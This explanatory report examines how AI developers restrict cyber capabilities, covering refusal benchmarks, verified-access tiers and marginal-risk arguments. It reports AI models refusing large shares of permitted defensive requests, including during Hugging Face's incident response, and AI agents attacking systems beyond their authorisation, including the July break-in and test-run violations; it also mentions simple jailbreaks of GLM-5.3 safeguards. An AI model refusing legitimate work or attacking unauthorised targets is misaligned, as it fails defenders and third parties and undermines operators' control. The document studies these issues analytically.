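A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, unless the user already knows where the flaw is. Anthropic uses this exception by listing repairs of "already identified" vulnerabilities as benign. But many defenders want a model to fix flaws they don't know about, which requires finding them.

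Later events support Moussouris's claim that a fix was impossible less than her prediction that it would interfere with ordinary programming. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, so some fix was possible, but the 99% figure covers only that technique and not every repair request that could expose a flaw. The new classifier also interfered with ordinary programming more often, as she had predicted.

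Anthropic's main reply was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 found those flaws too. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By the company's own standard, this was low-risk discovery that Fable had blocked only because of the safety margin.

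The two accounts differ on how much Fable did. Moussouris says the researchers used a manual process to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches, whereas Anthropic says the model itself wrote the one demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the model went beyond discovery and repair in that case, but much weaker models could have done the same.

Anthropic's reply is convincing about the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were already known, so the reply doesn't show that repair requests could never expose a flaw that only Fable can find. If Fable repairs such a flaw, the patch reveals the kind of discovery that Anthropic most wants to withhold. A classifier could prevent this only by blocking some valuable repairs. Moussouris's objection is therefore strongest against a restriction on finding difficult flaws.

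The objection that repairs reveal flaws is much weaker against a restriction on exploits. A model can patch a flaw without writing a working exploit for it, although Heldt and colleagues' results suggest that trying exploits would help it check the patch. A developer could therefore accept what repairs reveal and still block exploit writing.

The open letter made a broader claim than Anthropic did, arguing that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding flaws or at turning them into exploits. The claim about exploits was doubtful for hard targets, since the earlier Mythos Preview had been far better than the public models at exploiting browser flaws in ExploitBench. A classifier that stopped Fable from writing such exploits would have withheld a capability that attackers could not easily get from the public models.

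### What ten models refused

Anthropic's categories describe what it wants its classifiers to do, while *CyberDualEval* measured how classifiers and models behaved in practice, although it tested Anthropic's Opus models rather than Fable. It gave ten models one attempt at each of its 1,290 requests, which ask openly for an analysis, a proof of concept or an exploit. The benchmark counts 587 requests as safe (all 430 for analyses and the 157 for lower-level proofs of concept) and the rest as risky (the 273 for higher-level proofs of concept and all 430 for exploits).

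Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, and the other two answered some requests of each kind. The table shows the share of proof-of-concept requests that each closed model refused.

| Model | Lower-level proofs of concept | Higher-level proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
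| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |

The five strictest models refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, and nearly all of its 162 refusals of safe requests were for lower-level proofs of concept. It refused only five of the 430 analyses. If a developer considers every proof of concept risky, Astra's safeguards are a nearly perfect restriction, allowing about 99% of requests for the permitted stage and none for the other two. No filtering or unlearning experiment has been shown to separate stages this cleanly, though none has tried to measure this. The test was fairly easy for a classifier because each request plainly stated its stage.

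Opus 5.5 had the highest rate. It answered 37.6% of the safe requests, or about 221. It refused every proof of concept, so these were all analyses, and it refused about 209 of the 430 analyses, almost half. According to Anthropic's help page, Opus 5.5's cybersecurity fallbacks are for potentially higher-risk offensive work, so many of these refusals look like false positives. The model was capable of the work, succeeding on 78.1% of the safe requests it answered, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8.

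These figures overstate the loss to ordinary users in one respect, because *CyberDualEval* counts a fallback to another model as a refusal and ends the task, whereas in normal use the weaker model can answer. The fallback also limits how much a block protects. Fable sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 21.6% of the benchmark's risky tasks when tested directly. Anthropic accepts some of this risk because it aims to prevent uniquely dangerous behaviour rather than everything an attacker might find useful.

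No closed model separated lower-level from higher-level proofs of concept well. GPT-5.6 Terra refused slightly more of the higher-level ones, which are more dangerous, but it let most of both through. Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-level ones. One possible reason is that many lower-level proofs of concept cause crashes through memory errors, while many higher-level ones insert commands into web applications. Anthropic names memory errors in its high-risk category, and a classifier that reacts strongly to them would block more of the lower-level group.

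The three open-weight models rarely refused requests. Each received 1,290, of which GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and MiMo V2.6 Pro ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting the model, so someone running a private copy would not have encountered them.

### Who refuses, and when

Provider filters and fallbacks accounted for 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals (99.5%), and the models themselves declined the other 28 times. The models might have refused some of the filtered requests too, but the filters stopped those requests first. Classifiers and similar filters therefore did almost all of the blocking that users encountered, and the provider can adjust them without retraining the model.

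The filters acted at very different points. All but two of GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate, while Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal and GPT-5.6 Terra about 367,000. In 12 tasks that ended in refusal, these last two models had already left a working result in their workspace, including six exploits. When a model works as an agent, a classifier has to act before the model creates a dangerous file, as well as before it gives its final answer. The newer versions stopped much earlier, with GPT-6.1 Terra averaging about 1,500 tokens.

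Unverified statements about the user's purpose did not help the classifiers separate safe requests from risky ones. On a 50-task subset, the researchers added short explanations to the requests, such as that the user worked in a defensive security team. Three of the five models tested changed little. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered fewer safe ones, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and the share of risky requests it refused fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. A classifier cannot use such statements to give honest defenders more help without also giving it to anyone who makes the same claim.

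Most of the tests started each stage from scratch, but a real user often moves from one stage to the next in a single conversation. The benchmark's appendix compares both setups on GPT-5.6 Terra, using the same 50 tasks. Carrying the earlier work forward made the exploit phase much shorter but hardly changed the total number of refusals.

| Source of refusal | Fresh start at each stage | Earlier work carried forward |
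|---|---|---|
| Provider filter | 43 | 35 |
| The model itself | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 41 |

The filter stopped eight fewer requests, and the model declined five more. Perhaps the filter is more likely to classify an exploit request as routine when it follows a long analysis, while the model is better able to detect where the sequence is going. The shift could also be chance, since the test used one model and one run. The share of safe requests answered did not change, and the share of risky requests refused fell by 3.9 percentage points.

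### Hugging Face's refused requests

False positives can do the most harm when a defender is in a hurry. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *CyberDualEval*, citing Hugging Face's timeline of the incident, reports that frontier AI agents refused to help the company with critical defensive work during its response. Hugging Face then switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

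This is one company's experience, and the benchmark's brief account omits which models refused and what Hugging Face asked them to do. Still, it shows a weakness that a developer's list of categories can hide. Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and the study of malware as benign for Fable 5. But an incident responder has to give the model the attacker's commands and code, and a classifier applied to the whole conversation may flag that material even when the request is purely defensive.

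## Opening restricted stages to verified users

Whether exploit work is legal depends on who does it and whether the target's owner has agreed to it. A classifier can't determine either fact from a request, even if the user offers an explanation. A developer who checks users in advance can open a stage to only some of them.

Suppose 900 testers and 100 attackers send identical requests. If the developer decides by content alone, it must help all 1,000 or none. If it vets users instead, and approves 80% of the testers and 5% of the attackers, it helps 720 testers but turns away the other 180 and gives 5 attackers a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets. These figures are invented, but real vetting also rejects some honest users and approves some attackers.

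### Differential access

"Differential access" means shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. In its 2025 form, the strategy has three levels. A developer promotes access to weak capabilities, for instance by releasing a model's weights. It manages access to stronger ones with identity checks and finer controls. It denies access to the most dangerous ones by default and admits only a few carefully vetted defenders.

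Even the strictest level admits some users, because attackers may get similar capabilities by using open models, stealing a closed one or building their own. Defenders who had been refused all access would then face attacks they had no chance to prepare for. The developer also considers how securely a defender can use the model and how many other people depend on that defender. A large software supplier does well on both criteria, while a small hospital may badly need protection but be unable to keep a powerful model from intruders.

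One scheme under this strategy gives most users a model that blocks the proof-of-concept and exploit stages, and gives vetted security researchers a model that doesn't. The developer monitors how the researchers use it. The scheme is meant to serve many researchers and make open-source software safer. Under a stricter scheme, only the operator, perhaps a government, uses the model, and it runs simulated attacks on other organisations' systems as a service. The hospital could learn about its weaknesses without using the model itself.

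### Anthropic's three tiers

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project began on 7 April. It started with about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June additions included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic said at the time that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked exploit work for everyone.

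Under a separate Cyber Verification Program, vetted professionals faced fewer blocks on Anthropic's less powerful models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into a programme with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
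| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, so they differ in which stages they open, not in model strength. Proof-of-concept work is split between the first two tiers. Defense Access covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, and Red Team Access covers developing an exploit, though for many web flaws these are nearly the same work.

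The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and describes the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability, and must attest that it runs background checks. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) reports that existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a separate procedure.

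The application therefore covers authority over the target, which a classifier can't determine. But Anthropic accepts a team's word about its general practice and doesn't check each target as requests come in. It relies on monitoring to catch an approved tester who attacks somebody else's system. Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data, and people review the cases that its automated systems flag. Some organisations have an exemption for internal work.

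Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Nearly all of these belong to the last stage of the Cyber Kill Chain. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. A security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for its clients. Under the managed-service option, those clients never prompt the model themselves and receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

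### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI launched a similar programme in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation and penetration testing. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

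OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the difference in August. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how many they completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
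| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue switches off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The test shows how much attack work Blue withholds, but it doesn't measure how much defensive work Blue allows, because all the requests were advanced.

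However, in OpenAI's own run of ExploitBench, which requires the model to write browser exploits, Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns. Blue evidently doesn't stop all exploit writing. Sol may be more likely to comply with a benchmark task about a known flaw than with a bare request for an attack tool. The result also means that GPT-5.6-Cyber's main advantage for such work may be broader permissions rather than greater skill.

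The access a tier grants also depends on the model. At the end of November, OpenAI listed reduced refusals under Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but required Red for reduced refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A defender with only Blue approval has to choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less.

OpenAI controls the programme through identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal statements from users. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, which make stolen passwords less useful. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator decides which employees can turn them on. The rules forbid compromising any system without authorisation or beyond its scope, and members can't extend their access to customers. As with Anthropic's programme, some safeguards remain even at the top tier.

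### GPT-6 Cyber and agents that exceed their instructions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. To use it, an organisation needs approval for this particular model as well as Red approval, and API requests must come from approved networks by default. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its safety framework. The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra has the same rating. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

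Verifying a user doesn't guarantee how the user's agent will behave. After OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher authorises. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation.

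In a test that OpenAI designed around one known incident, GPT-5.6-Cyber violated its limits in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions. A security team may start thousands of runs, so a rate of 0.07% would still produce an occasional unauthorised attack, even when the customer is authorised.

Google has a comparable scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the cyber guardrails (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

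### Verified access in biology

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in all three tiers of the cyber programme, and vetted scientists got wider access through a separate process when Fable 5 came out.

Vetting users is also harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyber vetting is workable because the owner of a network can agree in writing to an attack on it, which makes the attack a legal test. Nobody can consent on behalf of the people a pathogen might infect, so a developer has to judge the institution, the purpose and the laboratory's safety, which are harder to check than a signed contract. Credentials alone aren't enough either, since the people in the five cases that Gounder discusses, where research with Claude raised concerns about weapons, were scientists.

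A developer could still open only some stages of biology work to verified users. A vaccine group, for example, might get help with design while help with release stays closed to everyone. This would protect against a vetted user who turned out to be dangerous only if that user couldn't manage the withheld stage alone.

Managed access to a biological design tool requires the developer to control where the tool runs. Evo 2's developers published its weights, so they can't decide who uses it, and the gap they left in its training data affects every user. A developer who hosted such a tool could offer the public a filtered version and give approved laboratories the complete one. With Roland and colleagues' removable modules, a single training run could produce both versions.

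Google DeepMind partly restricts access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Anyone can run predictions on a website, within limits, and academics can apply for the weights for non-commercial use. Once a laboratory has the weights, the developer cannot see how it uses them. A hosted tool lets the developer monitor use, but it requires scientists to send unpublished designs to the developer's servers, which a company working on a new drug may refuse to do.

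### Refusals after approval

Vetted users complain that approval doesn't reliably give them the access it is supposed to. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, Antipov (2026) summarises complaints from July by researchers, who said that the same request could get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on the third. They reported spending time rewording requests and proving that their work was legal instead of analysing code.

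Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains that this hurts defence because it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable, or may matter only in a rare configuration. Maintainers use a controlled attack to judge how urgent the repair is and later to check whether the repair works. On this view, a tier that allows discovery but blocks exploitation gives defenders a list of possible problems without the usual way of ranking them.

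The companies partly concede the complaint about inconsistency. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for permitted work, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response to researchers who kept getting them. The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% suggests that a developer can fix much of the problem within months, though this doesn't help people outside the Red tier.

### Who is left out

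O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start for large vendors but points out that these vendors depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. The independent maintainers of those projects will be the least prepared when similar models become widely available.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by letting maintainers and other individuals apply for Defense Access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, and Anthropic (2026) also offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. These measures give maintainers access to discovery and repair but not to exploit development, which both companies reserve for organisations. A small testing firm without accreditation can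 qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but it must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers. A talented researcher working alone has no normal route to that tier.

Foreign researchers face a less definite obstacle. Glasswing's members come from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access. Anthropic's published criteria contain no nationality test and accept some British accreditations. But the US government takes part in every review for the top tier, and the export controls of June 2026 showed that it can cut off foreign users within days. An electricity company in another country might reasonably hesitate to base its defences on access it could lose that quickly.

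### The case for open-weight models and wide release

David Bianco, of Cisco's security research group Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that defenders shouldn't depend on such permission at all. The penalty is the time they lose when a model's guardrails block legitimate work. His main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where having to switch to an open-weight model delayed the company's response. Hugging Face could switch because hosting open models is its business, but most organisations would have been stuck. Bianco wants security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to keep a fallback model ready or use one that doesn't refuse.

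He also claims that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders accept restrictions without getting a better model in return. For exploit writing, this was doubtful when he wrote it in August, because Kimi K3 had failed on ExploitBench a month earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in October made it more plausible. Keeping a fallback is good advice either way, because a refusal during an incident does harm however good the model is.

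Some researchers would choose local models even if vetting worked perfectly. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit trader Crowdfense, told TechCrunch that his colleagues use cloud models mostly to understand how programs work, but look for flaws and write exploits on local systems. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and sending it to an outside service risks a leak. Monitoring makes verified access safer but also keeps these users away, although the public may not mind if exploit traders get less help.

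Security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further than Bianco. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that developers should make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring and rapid response to deal with abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already get into most organisations by older methods, so they have less to gain from these capabilities. They also tend to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for and block them, and open models are only a few months behind. In his view, restrictions on closed models therefore mostly affect people who would use them for defence.

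This argument against vetting is strong for discovery and repair, where defenders can use their advantage in numbers, but weaker for exploits. If monitoring and blocking drive attackers away from closed models, removing the blocks would make those models more attractive to them. Monitoring also detects misuse only after it starts, and a model can produce a working exploit in one conversation. Saxe notes that AI had not yet caused a sharp change in attacks by July 2026, but this could be partly because developers had restricted their strongest models.

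### What the head start has achieved

The developers reply that restricted access gives defenders time. OpenAI describes a shrinking period in which defenders can prepare before attackers use equally strong AI at scale. If that is right, some unfair exclusions and wrongful refusals may be acceptable, provided that defenders use the time to repair their software.

There is good evidence that they are finding flaws and less evidence about repairs.

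| Effort | Flaws found | Progress on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April to July 2026 | Over 129,000, of which 33,000 were high-risk | Anthropic says cyber risk has not yet fallen enough |
| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel | 948, including 588 previously unknown | The system generated a patch for each, and OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 of high severity | Mozilla has released fixes for many |

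The Glasswing figures are Anthropic's own, as 정 reports them, and the other two rows come from OpenAI's research campaigns. Those campaigns show what a model can do for defenders, but not what vetted customers have achieved with it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of model usage for the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A well-funded attacker with an equally good model could afford that too, which is the best argument for giving defenders access first.

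SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that had been found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn, presumably because the patch had broken their exploits. This supports using AI for defence but provides little evidence about vetting users, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available.

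The value of the head start depends on how its length compares with repair time. If open models are a few months behind, as Saxe says, that is long enough for Mozilla, which can send users an update within days, but it may be far too short for a water company that can't easily switch off its control systems to update them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see repair as the real bottleneck. With 33,000 high-risk flaws waiting, maintainers who can't fix everything in time need to know which ones an attacker could really use, which makes Anley's point about exploits more important.

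## Combining permitted stages and getting blocked ones elsewhere

A restriction can completely block one stage and still do little to prevent attacks, because the attacker may be able to do much of that stage's work with the stages that remain open, or get it from another source.

### Permitted work that carries over

The three-stage calculation left out that attackers build each stage on the results of the one before, so help at one stage can raise the chance of success at the next. Suppose a developer withholds help at the second stage, but the model's good work at the first raises an attacker's chance at the second from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 16.2%, double the 8.1% that the developer expected. *CyberDualEval* found an effect of this kind in its proof-of-concept experiment, where both models wrote more exploits when they started from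 an advanced proof of concept.

Research has shown that harmless-looking parts spread across several requests can add up to a harmful whole. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that the parts can also come from several models.

Even repair, which hardly anyone wants to restrict, can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the fix for a Firefox flaw before the updated browser reaches users, leaving a period called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The model worked out the flaws from published fixes and wrote exploits that compromised six recent Firefox releases. Such an attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

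A restriction on finding flaws would not have prevented this, because defenders had already found the flaws. As defenders repair more flaws with AI, attackers will have more fixes to learn from. The remedy is to deliver updates faster, which is up to Mozilla, not the model's developer.

An attacker needs more than a working exploit. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that the attacker would also have to set up a website that uses the Firefox exploit, so several things must go right before anyone is harmed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stands by this but is less sure that "fine" is the right word.

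Permitted help also matters more if no single stage is holding attackers back. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this is true of most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If AI raises the chance of success at each of three stages from 0.34 to 0.74, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from about 4% to 40.5%, as in the original example. But withholding help at any one stage now leaves that chance at about 19% instead of 8.1%.

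### An outside source for the second stage

In the original example, withholding the model's help at the second stage cut the attack's chance of success from 40.5% to 8.1%. If the attacker takes the refused work to an outside model that raises that stage's chance of success to 0.4, the attack's chance becomes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 32.4%. This undoes three-quarters of the reduction, even though the outside model is worse than the restricted one, which would have raised the stage's chance to 0.5.

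The restricted model still contributes to this attack. If the outside model alone would raise the three stages' probabilities of success to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the attack would succeed 22.4% of the time. The other 10 percentage points come from the restricted model's help with the stages its developer permits.

The damage depends on how many attackers switch. If half of them do, the average chance of success is about 20%. Switching can also save money. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

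### How long a restriction keeps its value

A restriction reduces risk most while no other developer offers the blocked stage. In the example, it first removes 32.4 percentage points of risk, then only 8.1 once an outside model reaches 0.4, and none once one reaches 0.5, yet it hinders defenders about as much throughout. A developer should therefore restrict a dangerous stage from the day of release and review the restriction regularly. Classifiers suit this approach better than filtering because a developer can relax them within weeks, whereas reversing filtering takes further training.

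Developers of open-weight models have to decide before release. As AISI points out, they can't withdraw a model, monitor its use or ban users once people have copies.

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a restriction on a closed model can last. AISI measured it in July 2026 by matching open-weight models with earlier closed models of similar cyber ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry published for Epoch AI in October, gives a more recent estimate. The table measures every lag from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's release.

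| Tester | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
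| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 4–5 months |

Barry's own figure is six to seven months because he counts back from October instead of from GLM-5.3's release, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's test. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of Epoch AI's scores rest on only a few tests. The scores also predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

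AISI's results suggest that open models catch up sooner on separate skills than on long attacks, though AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. If the pattern is real, open models will be able to help with a single blocked stage before they can help with a whole attack.

The lag at a particular stage can also close abruptly. In July, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 came out the following month, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits by itself. The researchers also got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports their finding about exploits.

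Z.ai did try to give defenders some time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments.

Closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than the earlier one and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model could match this result in the first half of 2027. These measurements cover only cybersecurity, so they can't be used to predict when open models will catch up in biology.

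### Capability gain and Log4Shell

A failed safeguard is also less serious when attackers can get the same help from other tools. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. One of its measures, capability gain, is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for output that could do severe harm and either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. Output full of false leads scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to sort through it. A jailbreak that scores 0 is classed as informational and not assessed further.

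Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find it then, and no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would have a capability gain of 0 today, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

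A score of 0 is reasonable for Log4Shell because the scanners that removed the attacker's advantage also show organisations what to repair. But the score could also drop to 0 because another company released a model that finds the same unknown flaws and has no effective safeguards. The flaws would still be unrepaired and more attackers could find them, so the overall danger would have grown even though the measured severity of the jailbreak had fallen.

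### Should developers measure themselves against rivals?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open models by their marginal risk. Because the safeguards on closed models can fail too, they don't assume that closed models are safer. They also say an assessment should anticipate how defences will change in response to a new risk.

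*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to releases, treating an open model's added risk as minimal if the model offers only what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It therefore recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. It also cautions that a comparison on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later. Saxe's argument against restricting closed models relies on a similar comparison.

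Several companies have written such comparisons into their safety policies. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because the added risk would be small. Anthropic would then also argue for US regulation. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar change if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

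Williams and colleagues object that safeguards could erode across the industry. One company with weak safeguards might lead many others to lower theirs at once, or small increases in risk might build up unnoticed. A company also can't easily check how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. If it overestimates the rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it may wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. They compare relaxing safeguards because of a rival to an airline asking a regulator for permission to lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths.

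The three-stage example shows how small increases add up. Suppose the best available help raises the second stage to 0.1, and each new model raises it by another 0.05. Each release adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 4 percentage points, to the chance of a successful attack. After eight releases, the second stage is at 0.5 and the attack's chance of success is back at 40.5%. Every developer could truthfully say it had added little. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the same objection with ten companies that each add 1% in a month. The post concedes in a footnote that adding these figures can overstate the total, because two models may enable the same harm.

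Supporters of marginal risk assessment don't all use the same baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares AI with earlier technologies such as search engines, whereas the company policies compare it with other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it. In the example, the risk after the eighth release is 4 points higher than with only the seven earlier models, but 32.4 points higher than before the first release.

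Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one developer should block one stage today, because a block that changes nothing for attackers only hurts defenders. It works badly as a rule for the whole industry because it sets no limit on total risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competitor doesn't solve this, since its standard could still fall whenever the weakest competitor's did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but warns that companies might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. Somebody therefore also has to compare total risk with its level on a fixed date.

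There is some evidence that safety commitments weaken. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse changes that had weakened its commitments to pause development. This doesn't show that comparisons with rivals caused those changes.

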